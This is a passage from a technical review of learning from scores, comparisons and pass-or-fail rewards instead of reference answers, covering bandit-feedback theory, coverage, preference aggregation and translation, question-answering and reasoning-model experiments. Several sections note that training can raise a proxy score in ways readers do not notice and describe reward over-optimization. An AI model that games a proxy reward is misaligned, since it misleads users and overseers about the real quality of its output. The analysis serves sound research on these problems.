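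This result calls for caution for several reasons. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers, and Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems before. Another of the paper's experiments uses other researchers' evaluation of the untrained model, which gave it 88% on GSM8K. A 13-number update improved on that score by less than four points, so part of the 15-point gain may depend on how the researchers prompted the model or read its answers. The reward was also free of human error, and the study covers mathematics only. It shows that a low bit count need not prevent learning, but not that star ratings are as clean a signal as an answer key.

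### The price of bandit information

Learning theorists have stated more exactly what is lost without reference answers in classification. In each of T rounds, a learner sees an input and assigns it one of K labels. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes full information, where the learner then sees the correct label, from bandit feedback, where it finds out only whether its own label was right.

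The learner chooses among a set of rules, called the hypothesis class H, each of which assigns a label to every input. Two kinds of guarantee are common:

- A mistake bound limits the number of errors the learner can make, in the worst case, when some rule in H is perfect.
- Regret is the number of errors the learner makes beyond those of the best rule in H. If the learner makes 130 errors and the best rule would have made 100, the regret is 30.

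Suppose there are ten labels and the same input keeps coming back. With full information, the learner makes at most one mistake. With bandit feedback, it has to try the labels one by one, and trying them in random order leads to 4.5 mistakes on average.

*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) compares the lowest error a learner can achieve when told only whether its answer was right with the lowest it can achieve when shown the correct answer. With K possible answers, the ratio is at most 8K log K if some rule is always right. If no rule is, the ratio of regrets grows roughly as √K. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) lowers the first bound to a constant times K for learners that make some of their choices at random, and for some classes of rules no algorithm can do better.

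These are worst cases over all hypothesis classes. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, asked how the regret depends on the size of the class, |H|. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible regret is the smaller of two expressions:

|H| + √T and √(K × T × log |H|)

"The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification" studies learners that are told only whether the label they chose was correct, which is called bandit feedback. It shows that the best achievable regret is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of |H| + √T and √(K × T × log |H|), where T is the number of rounds, K is the number of possible labels, and H is the finite class of hypotheses the learner is compared against. With full information, where the learner sees the correct label every round, the regret is about √(T × log |H|). The second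 bandit expression is larger than this by a factor of √K, which is the usual estimate of what bandit feedback loses, but the first doesn't depend on K. If the class is small and the number of rounds is large, √T outweighs |H|, and the regret is almost the same as with full information.

For example, take an image classifier with 10,000 possible labels that makes a million predictions. If it chooses among 1,000 rules, the first expression is 2,000 and the second is about 263,000. If it chooses among a billion rules, the first is useless and the second is about 455,000, a hundred times the figure for full information. (The formulas leave out constants, so only the orders of magnitude count.)

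The disadvantage of learning without reference answers can vanish because each input has just one correct label. When the user confirms a label, the learner also knows that the other K − 1 are wrong, so it has learned as much as it would have from a reference. It makes extra mistakes only while finding out which rules are usually right, and with a small class it makes about |H| of them, however many rounds follow. If up to s labels can be correct for the same input, Erez and colleagues can guarantee only a bound of |H| + √(s × T) on the extra mistakes. A sentence usually has many good translations, so translation lacks some of this advantage.

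### Treating every sentence as a label

A sequence model could be treated as a classifier with one label for every possible output. For outputs of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, the number of labels K is about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹. The second expression exceeds the number of rounds T until T exceeds K, and a regret bound above T is uninformative because a learner can't make more than T mistakes in T rounds. The first expression doesn't help either, because a model with billions of parameters can represent far more rules than there will ever be ratings.

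*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which only the last layer is trained. The model produces N tokens from a vocabulary of k. Each input has a single correct output, which earns a reward of 1, and every other output earns 0. The task has a margin γ, which measures how clearly the right token can be told from the wrong ones. With reference answers, the learner makes about 1/γ² mistakes, regardless of N and k. With only the final reward and no useful starting model, it makes about k^N/γ². No algorithm can do substantially better in that setting, so the exponential growth with length is not an artefact of a crude bound.

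A thief facing a lock with four ten-digit dials may have to try all 10,000 combinations if he learns only whether the lock opens. If each dial clicked at the right digit, 40 tries would be enough. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove the equivalent for sequences of N tokens drawn from a vocabulary of size k. When the learner can check after each token whether the output is still correct, the number of checks falls from k^N to N × k. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, it falls from 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ to 600,000.

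Yet developers train sequence models on a few thousand judgments. They can do this because outputs share features and the model is already good before the feedback starts.

### Shared features

In the classification bounds, a verdict on one label gives no information about the others, but a judgment of "dicker Wald" also gives information about similar sentences. If the score is a weighted sum of d features of the output, the learner only has to find d weights. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes an algorithm, XPO, that comes within ε of the best policy after about d²/ε² ratings, regardless of the number of possible outputs. With 100 features and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about a million ratings, which a large service could collect.

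Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model also has shared features, but the learner still needs exponentially many attempts because the reward is all-or-nothing and every near miss scores zero. With a weighted sum, a sentence with one wrong word scores nearly as well as a perfect one, so the learner can improve one feature at a time. A five-star rating also gives partial credit, which makes it better than a unit test in this respect, even though the test is more consistent.

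### Coverage by the starting model

Coverage also makes learning feasible in practice. It is the degree to which the starting model already has a fair chance of producing good outputs. Let α be the probability that the starting model assigns to the correct output. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, on inputs where α is not negligible, about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward checks are enough to raise that probability to 1 − ε. This bound no longer contains the term k^N. The translation model would produce "Es war ein dichter Wald" about once in 33 draws, so 1/α is 33. Without a starting model, the corresponding number for five tokens would be 2.4 × 10²².

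Training on pass-or-fail rewards therefore needs relatively few checks where the model sometimes succeeds, but can be infeasible where it never does. Once a model trained on references has reached a certain error rate, getting well below that rate using only a reward at the end of each output can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with output length. Training on more references would avoid this exponential growth. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu see signs of the same barrier in Qwen3-8B. On 500 maths problems, further training raised the model's chance of a correct answer across most of the difficulty range, but at the hardest end the chance was zero both before and after.

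*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the idea directly. The researchers chose a target quotation and used full supervision to make some copies of a model more likely to produce it and others less likely. They then rewarded the models only for producing it. Success depended strongly on the starting probability. Models that almost never produced the quotation, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B Base, failed completely because their samples contained hardly anything to reward.

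Studies of training on maths and code are consistent with this theory. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning beat their starting models when each gets a few tries at a problem, but the starting models often catch up when both get many. One prominent interpretation is that the training mostly makes existing successes more frequent. The theorems describe worst cases, so they don't prove that training can do nothing else. In practice, a model that improves on the problems it can solve may begin to solve others occasionally, and training can then reinforce those new successes.

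Foster and colleagues add that a lack of coverage need not be paid for in ratings. They define a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability of an output under the best policy and under the starting model:

C = max p_best(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)

In the three-output example with a drift penalty of 0.5, the best policy produced B with a probability of 0.55 and the starting model with 0.30, so C is 1.8. C is roughly the number of outputs one must draw to get a good one. A method that samples from its current policy and asks for judgments, as online versions of DPO do, may need about C ratings (or e^(R/β), if that is smaller, where R is the range of the scores and β the drift penalty). An algorithm that looks for informative outputs can use far fewer ratings, but Foster and colleagues prove that it must still draw about as many outputs from the model. This would save money,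 because drawing an output costs a fraction of a cent and a human rating costs much more. So far the guarantee covers only models with a simple linear structure.

Coverage comes mainly from references and other text that people wrote. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure gaps in coverage by the share of good outputs that the model makes at least N times less likely than they are in the training data. This share determines how well a user would do by drawing about N outputs and keeping the best. They prove that ordinary next-token training reduces this share faster than it reduces its own loss. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, however, coverage got worse while the model's fit to the training distribution kept improving. When this happens, the version with the lowest loss is not the best one to train further on ratings.

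### One verdict at the end, or one at each step

Feedback on whole outputs is far less useful than feedback on each step only when good outputs are hard to find, as in the lock example. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares the two as statistical problems. As Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu summarise its result, a learner can fit a reward estimator to verdicts on complete outputs with an amount of data that grows only polynomially with their length. The search for an output that the estimator scores highly may still grow exponentially.

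*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that, when learning from a fixed log, replacing a label on each of H steps with a single label for the whole sequence multiplies the data needed by exactly one more factor of H. A 20-step output therefore needs about 20 times as much data, a large increase but far from an exponential one. Credit assignment is thus a moderate problem if the log already contains good outputs, and a lack of good outputs is more serious.

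### What comparisons can and cannot identify

Data identify a quantity if no two values of it would produce the same data. Comparisons do not identify scores under the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the gap between them. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 predict the same preferences as scores of −4.1 and −4.6. If zero marks the point below which an answer does more harm than good, both answers are useful under the first pair of scores and harmful under the second, and no number of comparisons between them would show which is true.

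A preference for A over B doesn't show whether either is good, because comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. A learner that must choose between A and B doesn't need that constant. It matters when the system could also decline to answer or pass the question to a person, and when a developer has to decide whether a model is fit for release. One-star ratings for both A and B would show that raters thought both were poor. Comparing them with an option of known value, such as no answer, would also supply the missing information if raters could judge that comparison fairly.

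It is harder to recover the size of a quality gap between two outputs from comparisons than to recover which output is better. A rater who always picks the better output makes the same choice whether B is slightly better than A or a hundred times better. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the best policy can be impossible to determine from such a rater's choices, or when the formula that turns gaps into win rates is unknown. Comparisons convey the size of a gap only through the rater's inconsistency, because people make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality.

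When training improves some replies at the expense of others, the size of each gain or loss matters. For example, a change to a shared parameter may improve a reply about medicine and slightly worsen two replies about films. Rankings would record one win and two losses, without showing that the medical answer matters more. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses a similar case to show that no algorithm restricted to rankings within each prompt can always select the model people would prefer overall.

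### Are comparisons harder to learn from than scores?

Comparisons can't contain more information than scores, because you can work out a comparison from two scores but not two scores from a comparison. Wang and colleagues nevertheless showed that learning from comparisons need not be much harder. Their method sits between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from scores, and it keeps a list of all the scoring functions that fit the raters' answers so far. When the algorithm needs a score for an output, the method checks whether those functions agree. If they do, it returns their score without asking the raters. If they don't, it has raters compare the output repeatedly with one fixed output and converts the win rate into a score. A win rate of 73%, for example, becomes a score 1 point above that of the fixed output.

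A learning algorithm trained on pairwise preferences needs no more training samples than it would with real scores, and the number of human judgments it needs depends on the complexity of the scoring function, not the length of training. These results hold if the formula that converts score differences into preference probabilities is known and its slope never gets too close to zero. In practice, developers assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which real raters may not follow.

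*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the standard reward estimator, trained on a fixed set of comparisons, for scores that depend on d features. After n comparisons its error is about √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. But this error is an average weighted towards the kinds of output that raters compared. The estimate for an output that rarely appeared in the data can be far too high, and a policy that always picks the highest estimate will then pick that output. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which such a policy stays at least 0.1 below the best achievable score on average, however many comparisons it has.

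Their remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate and choose the output with the highest result. If the data cover the good outputs well enough, the loss shrinks as √(d/n) too. This gives a theoretical explanation for the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured, and a reason to keep a policy close to outputs that people have judged. Zhu and colleagues also found that InstructGPT's practice of splitting a ranking of several outputs into separate pairs leads to the right answer with enough data, but uses the data less efficiently than fitting the whole ranking at once.

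Large differences in score are also hard to measure from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an output that scores 5 points higher than its rival wins 99.3% of the time, and one that scores 6 points higher wins 99.8%. Telling these two leads apart takes dozens of times as many comparisons as telling a lead of 0 from a lead of 1, where the win rates are 50% and 73%. For this reason, the bounds proved for online learning from comparisons used to grow exponentially with the range of the scores, and some researchers suspected this was unavoidable.

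*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number of comparisons needed does not have to grow exponentially with the reward range. Many earlier methods compared the current model's outputs with those of the starting model. As training goes on, raters prefer the current model's outputs nearly every time, even when they are mediocre, so the ratings stop being informative. The paper's method periodically replaces the model used for comparison with the latest version of the model being trained, which keeps the two outputs close in quality. The number of comparisons then grows only polynomially with the range. Whether comparisons are harder to learn from than scores therefore depends a good deal on which pairs the raters see.

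All of these results count judgments on the assumption that scores and comparisons cost the same to collect and are equally trustworthy. Real raters may be far more consistent at one than at the other, and theory cannot determine whether they are.

### When users want different things

So far, the raters have shared one set of scores. Suppose instead that 60% of users gain 1 point from output A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 5 points from B and nothing from A. If everyone votes for what they prefer, A wins 60 to 40, but the average benefit is 0.6 points for A and 2.0 for B.

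Inconsistent choices can partly correct this. If each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the A supporters, who care a little, choose A 73% of the time, and the B supporters choose B 99% of the time. B then wins 56% of all comparisons. The correction is limited because the formula's choice probabilities level off when the gap in benefit is large. If A's supporters gain 3 points instead of 1, A wins 57.4% of comparisons, although B still has the higher average benefit (2.0 against 1.8).

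A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.3 points would also produce a win rate of 57.4%, but in that population A is the better choice. Collecting more data would not help, because both populations produce the same data even though the right answer differs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states the general result that, even with one prompt and two responses, comparisons cannot reliably identify the response with the higher average benefit unless the formula linking gaps to win rates is linear.

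Knowing who made each choice would help. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many repeated comparisons by a single user recover that user's scores, apart from the usual constant. In practice, the data often don't identify users, and a user may contribute only one comparison, which makes it impossible to sort people into groups and estimate each group's scores.

Ratings can do better if a point means the same to every rater, but that is a strong assumption. Per-rater standardisation, a common way of cleaning ratings that Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used, also removes differences in how much raters gain. In the example, it turns a gain of 1 and a gain of 5 into the same number, so A wins again. This is the right correction if the two groups merely use the scale differently, but not if the B supporters truly benefit more, and it is impossible to tell which is true from the ratings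 alone.

### A reference answer is not full information either

In classification theory, a learner has full information if it can work out afterwards how every possible label would have scored. One correct label is enough if all the others are wrong. Daniely and Halbertal allow several correct labels and give the learner the complete list. Nobody supplies a list of all the good translations of a sentence, so a single reference leaves the others unscored, and full supervision treats them as wrong. For example, training on "Auf der Insel war dichter Wald" lowers the probability of "Es war ein dichter Wald" as well as that of the version with the error.

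A reference also contains no information about how bad the alternatives are. In the three-output example, training on B lowered the logit of A by 0.6 and that of C by only 0.1 because A was more probable, even though the user would have given A twice C's score. One rating of each would have shown this with less than 5 bits of feedback in total.

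## Experiments with feedback computed from hidden references

To measure how much worse a model learns from scores than from references, researchers can train two copies of it on the same data, one with scores and one with references. Human ratings for hundreds of thousands of outputs would cost too much, so most early experiments computed the scores instead. The researchers took a dataset with reference answers, hid the references from the model, and had a program score each output by its overlap with the reference. Sokolov and colleagues borrowed this design for translation from research on bandit learning, where it was already standard. The model trained on scores usually performs better than the starting model but worse than the model trained on references.

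These experiments may overstate how well weak feedback works. A program gives the same translation the same score every time, whereas people disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments. The training score is also identical or closely related to the evaluation metric, so a model can raise its score in ways that no reader would notice. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites a team whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up in human evaluation.

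The translation results below date from 2017 to 2021 and come from models far weaker than current ones, so their absolute scores are only of historical interest. The relative gains from feedback scores and references are more informative, as is the debate these results prompted about what training on feedback changes in a model.

### From parliament to news and talks

Kreutzer and colleagues trained a French-to-English system on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then adapted it to news commentary, with 40,000 training sentences, and to TED talks, with 153,000. For each sentence, the system sampled one translation and received its score on gGLEU, a metric related to BLEU but designed for single sentences. The table shows the news commentary results for the version of the system that splits rare words into pieces.

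| Training after the parliamentary data | Sentences processed | BLEU on news | BLEU on parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 27.20 | 31.81 |
| Comparisons | 8,000 | 28.99 | 30.91 |
| Scores | 543,000 | 30.09 | 30.09 |
| Scores with an average-reward baseline | 755,000 | 31.28 | 29.88 |
| References | 160,000 | 33.31 | 27.14 |

Training on scores with a baseline gained 4.08 points, two thirds of the 6.11 points gained by training on references. A model trained from scratch on the 40,000 news references, without the parliamentary data, reached 23.01, much worse than a good starting model with no news references.

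However, the learner went through the news sentences about 19 times and received a score for each new translation, so human raters would have had to judge some 755,000 translations to replace 40,000 references. Kreutzer and colleagues also used another 1,000 sentences with references to decide when to stop training.

The model trained on scores lost 1.9 points on parliamentary text, its original subject, while the model trained on references lost 4.7. It also lost less for each point it gained on news, about half a point compared with about three quarters, so its smaller overall change does not fully explain the difference. Training on scores probably caused less forgetting because it only adjusts the probabilities of translations the model already produces, while training on references pushes the model towards wording it would not have chosen.

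On TED talks, training on scores with a baseline raised BLEU from 24.35 to 30.24, the largest gain in the study. A model trained from scratch on the 153,000 TED references reached 32.81. With that many references available, starting from an already trained model no longer made up for training without them.

### Why comparisons gained so little

Training on pairwise comparisons gained at most 1.79 points on news commentary and 0.26 on TED talks. Training on scores without a baseline gained up to 2.89 points on news commentary and 5.18 on TED talks. Scores without a baseline are the fairer point of reference because the comparisons had no baseline either.

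Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the small number of updates to the lower noise of paired gradients. But they kept the version of the model that did best on the validation sentences, so a low count can also mean that training soon stopped helping. Other details support this reading. The step sizes that worked best for comparisons were smaller than those for scores, by a factor of 10 on news and 100 on TED. After training on TED comparisons, the model's score on parliamentary text had barely changed, staying within a few hundredths of a point of where it began.

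The way the method sampled pairs probably accounts for part of this. The second translation contains one absurd word, drawn from the reversed distribution, and that word will often decide which translation wins. The feedback then only penalizes a word to which the learner already gave a very low probability. The choices that matter, such as "dicht" or "dick", rarely decide the outcome. Feedback that included the size of the difference between the two scores gained only 0.07 points more on news than feedback that gave the winner alone.

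Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because the method drew pairs in the same way for both subjects and still gained several times as much on news as on TED. The study did not include a run that drew both translations from the model's ordinary distribution, so it cannot separate the effect of the sampling from the effect of using comparisons. Its results are therefore weak evidence against comparisons in general.

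### Coarse, noisy and skewed ratings

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, made the computed scores more like human ones. They translated TED talks from German and Chinese into English, using a policy gradient with a critic, and distorted each sentence's BLEU score before the learner received it. They tried three distortions separately:

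- **Coarse ratings.** They rounded scores to a few levels. Six levels worked as well as exact scores, and with only two levels the models still improved by at least a point.
- **Noisy ratings.** They added random errors modelled on 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had rated. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. Errors with a fifth of the human variance did no harm, while errors with the full variance cut the gain by about 30%.
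- **Skewed ratings.** They raised scores to a power to imitate harsh or generous raters. Most settings preserved at least 90% of the gain. The harshest imitation rater, who turned a score of 0.3 into 0.008, reduced it by up to 35%.

The most harmful kind of distortion depends on what the learner does with the scores. Nguyen and colleagues found that noise did the most harm. *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (2020) applied similar distortions to a learner that only had to choose among existing translation systems. The distortions made little difference overall, and skew did the most harm.

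These results are encouraging about random error, which averages out over many ratings, but they provide no evidence about errors that raters share. If most people overrate fluent translations that leave something out, training on more ratings will teach the model to leave things out.

More than 95% of the sentences in the feedback stage had already appeared in the supervised stage, so the gains on those sentences mostly reflect better translations of familiar text. A German-to-English model that had made only one pass through its references gained 7.07 points on those sentences from scores and 2.94 from another pass with references. On new sentences, references helped more, adding 3.94 points against 1.61 from scores. Fully trained models gained slightly more from scores than from references on new German sentences (1.82 against 1.48) and slightly less on new Chinese ones (0.86 against 1.18).

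The results on new sentences are also preferable because of how the translations were chosen. On familiar sentences, the researchers scored translations sampled at random from the model. That score rises if the model merely samples its most probable words more often, even if its most probable translation stays the same. On new sentences, the model always used its most probable word at each step, which removes most of this effect.

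### The 2017 shared task

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a public competition in which Amazon and Heidelberg University tested the idea under stricter rules. Teams trained German-to-English systems mostly on news and parliamentary text, then connected them to a server that sent about 1.3 million sentences from product descriptions in Amazon's shop, one at a time. A system could submit only one translation of each sentence, and it received a score between 0 and 1 before getting the next sentence.

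The hidden references were messy. Editors had written them to read well on a shopping site, so "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" ("burn time: at least 40 hours") became "40 hour minimum burn time". A literal translation would score poorly against it. About half of the data was originally English text translated into German. The organisers reversed the direction, so the "reference" was sometimes a seller's clumsy product description.

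| System | Average score per sentence |
|---|---|
| Copy the German text unchanged | 0.05 |
| Neural system, no learning | 0.171 |
| The same system, learning from scores | 0.183 |
| The same system, learning from scores with a baseline | 0.164 |
| University of Maryland, training data chosen to suit the shop | 0.191 |
| Neural system trained on the hidden references | 0.601 |

The averages are calculated from the published totals. Learning from scores closed only about 3% of the gap to the system trained on the references. That system had an unfair advantage because it was tested on the same sentences it had trained on. The averages for the learning systems also include their early translations and those they sampled to explore. Even so, the result is much less impressive than the two thirds of the gap closed on news commentary, where the learner saw every sentence many times and was tested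 after training.

The Maryland team's winning entry used no feedback. The team retrained its model on the existing reference translations most similar to the incoming German sentences. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017) reports that when the team added reinforcement learning, quality first fell because of exploration and then gradually recovered. In this competition, choosing better among old references helped more than learning from 1.3 million scores.

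The organisers also inserted the same 4,000 sentences at regular intervals to track progress. The average sentence-level BLEU, which the systems were optimizing, sometimes kept rising while BLEU for the whole set fell. The two measures count the same overlaps and differ only in how they combine them. If training can make two such similar measures diverge, it can more easily make a score diverge from what readers want.

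### Question answering from a weak start

In *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022) asked how good a model has to be before scores can improve it. Their system answers a question by highlighting a passage in a given paragraph, so it has far fewer possible outputs than a translation system, which writes its own text. The simulated user gave a score of 1 if the passage matched the hidden answer exactly and −0.1 otherwise.

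The researchers started with 64, 256 or 1,024 reference answers and then made one pass through the rest of each dataset using only feedback. The table gives F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the highlighted words overlap with the reference.

| Dataset | From 64 references | From 1,024 references | All references |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 → 81.6 | 78.0 → 85.2 | 92.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 → 67.5 | 66.2 → 70.5 | 80.0 |
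| Natural Questions | 21.8 → 61.8 | 61.8 → 67.9 | 81.2 |
| NewsQA | 20.6 → 1.1 | 55.1 → 56.3 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 → 17.5 | 34.2 → 62.1 | 78.6 |
| SearchQA | 34.4 → 3.1 | 65.0 → 70.3 | 83.8 |

On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, training on 64 references and a large number of right-or-wrong verdicts gave most of the improvement that training on the whole reference set gave. With the same number of references, the performance of the models for NewsQA and SearchQA collapsed during training. With 1,024 references, every model improved.

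A weak start was therefore risky, but it did not always lead to failure. The SQuAD model succeeded from a score of 18.0, while the SearchQA model collapsed from 34.4, the highest score among the models with 64 references. Gao, Choi and Artzi suspect that the quality of the feedback explains the difference. SearchQA and TriviaQA pair questions with automatically matched web pages, so the hidden answer can be wrong or mark only one of several correct places, and the simulated user then rejects good answers. Such errors seem to make training fail only when the initial model is weak.

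Deliberately flipping 8% or 20% of the verdicts at random had a similar effect. Training that worked without this noise usually still worked with it, but the SQuAD model with 64 references failed at 20%. With 64 references, the outcome also depended on chance. Of five HotpotQA runs, each with a different set of references, four succeeded and one, which started from a very low score, did not. With 1,024 references, results hardly varied between runs.

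The starting references can also come from a different dataset. Models trained on one full dataset and then moved to another improved by more than 2 points in 22 of 30 combinations. In the most extreme case, a TriviaQA model rose from 0.2 to 73 on HotpotQA, and the researchers repeated this result from other starting points. A low score on a new task doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill. This model had already learned to find answers in text and may have needed only a few lucky successes to apply that skill to a new format.

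Collecting all the verdicts before training on them gave mixed results. On SQuAD with 256 references, it raised F1 to 86.2, compared with 82.0 for updating during collection, because the model could go over the data several times. On SearchQA with 1,024 references, it reduced F1 to 4.1, whereas updating during collection had improved it. The researchers later replaced the simulated user with real users, and *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports improvement over time across thousands of interactions.

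### The objection that training only sharpens the model

In these experiments, the score on the chosen metric usually went up. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that the feedback was the cause. They trained a German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, which raised its test score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

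Their explanation is that training makes the model's distribution more sharply peaked. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.9 and every draw receives the same positive reward. The word is drawn nine times in ten, and each time its probability rises. Each draw of another word lowers it by much more, so over many draws the effects would cancel out. But a translation system seldom meets the same context more than a few times, and in most contexts it never draws another word. The model then becomes more confident in what it already preferred, which can improve BLEU slightly even though the reward carries no information.

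Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of about 31,000, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the best word, 1 for the other words in the model's top ten, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the best word reached first place only if it had started in second. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved even after a million steps. In their translation system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half of the time. If those conditions are typical, training on scores can correct few errors except those where the right word already ranks near the top.

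Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the test had left the model nothing to learn, because Choshen and colleagues had computed rewards from the same data on which the model had trained. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer also used familiar data, one score per sentence raised BLEU from 34.12 to at most 34.51. They then adapted a model trained on news and other general text to TED talks.

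| Training on the TED talks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.35 |
| The same reward for every output | 20.35 |
| One score per sentence | 22.62 |
| One score per sentence, with a baseline | 24.53 |
| Five scored translations per sentence | 27.08 |
| References | 29.38 |

The reward clearly mattered here. The constant reward sharpened the model's distribution more than any other method, by both measures, but produced no gain. Training the model on its own translations without scores didn't either. One score per sentence with a baseline recovered nearly half of the gain from references, and five scores recovered three quarters.

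The reply refutes the claim that sharpening explains all gains. It doesn't fully explain the original result, because a constant reward gained 0.4 points in Choshen and colleagues' experiments and almost none in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's, even on familiar data. The warning about distant words also still holds in a weaker form. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that correct words can rise out of the lowest ranks, and that more varied sampling moved more of them. But they agree that all of these methods would fail on an untrained model.

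### The same dispute about reasoning models

In 2025 the argument resumed, this time about language models trained with automatic checks on mathematics and code. Researchers measure the effect of this training with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Training that only made existing successes more frequent would raise pass@1 but not pass@k for large k.

According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models overtook the trained ones on pass@k once k reached the hundreds, and that the problems only the trained model solved made up 0 to 1% of two mathematics tests. Yang compared 20 published models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the starting models they were trained from, all of which already wrote out long chains of reasoning. Yang divided the gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the length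 limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. The third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved at first, 3.5% still counted as such after Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

Two smaller checks gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested an untrained model 64 times on each of 29 school-level problems that the model had begun to answer correctly after training. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised pass@1 for a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points, but with 64 tries per problem, the untrained version solved more problems than the trained one.

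The pattern may extend beyond mathematics. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of models on tasks that require using software tools over several steps, which a base model has seldom seen in its training text. On a simulated shopping site, a 31-billion-parameter base model failed all 128 tries on 12% of tasks, and its fully trained counterpart did so on 44%. The trained version succeeded on every try for 26% of tasks, while the base model did so for none. The developers of these models have not published their full training methods, which usually include training on references, so reinforcement learning alone may not explain the added failures.

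"Sharpening" doesn't fully describe what changes, however. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect without training by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution. On 120 competition problems, this was no better than always taking the most probable token, while reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. Sharpening the base model's distribution could not have produced these changes, because they replaced its most probable token with a different one.

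These findings are compatible with the results on pass@k. A base model can produce a good solution only once in 64 tries because it makes the wrong choice at a few early points. Correcting those choices makes the solution common, even though the base model could already reach it. Someone who asks a question once is then more likely to get a good answer, whether or not training made new solutions possible.

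There is also evidence that training can enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. Yang cites earlier work in which prolonged training did this, although for ProRL v2, a model from that line of work, the whole gain on Yang's physics problems came from finishing in time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer increase, with an average pass@256 that was 9.8 points above the base models. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability and adds guidance from a teacher before the reinforcement learning begins. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the same experiments ended about half a point below the base models, so the gain depended on the teacher's guidance, which provides help that a score does not contain. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cautions that even after a gain at 256 tries, the model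 may have acquired a new strategy or may only have become more likely to use one that was too rare to appear in the base model's samples.

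## Experiments with recruited raters: ratings against comparisons

In 2018, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected five-point ratings and comparisons of the same translations, then trained a reward estimator and a translation system on each set. They did this because an attempt to learn from shoppers' star ratings had failed, and they blamed the failure on unreliable raters.

### Eight hundred translations judged in two ways

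The researchers translated German sentences from TED talks into English with two systems, one trained on general text and one adapted to the talks. They kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but far apart on an automatic quality metric. Sixteen people rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen people saw the same translations in pairs and chose the better one or stated no preference. All were university students fluent in German and English, and none saw a reference translation. Raters saw a quarter of the material twice, so the researchers could also check how consistent each rater was.

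To measure agreement they used Krippendorff's alpha:

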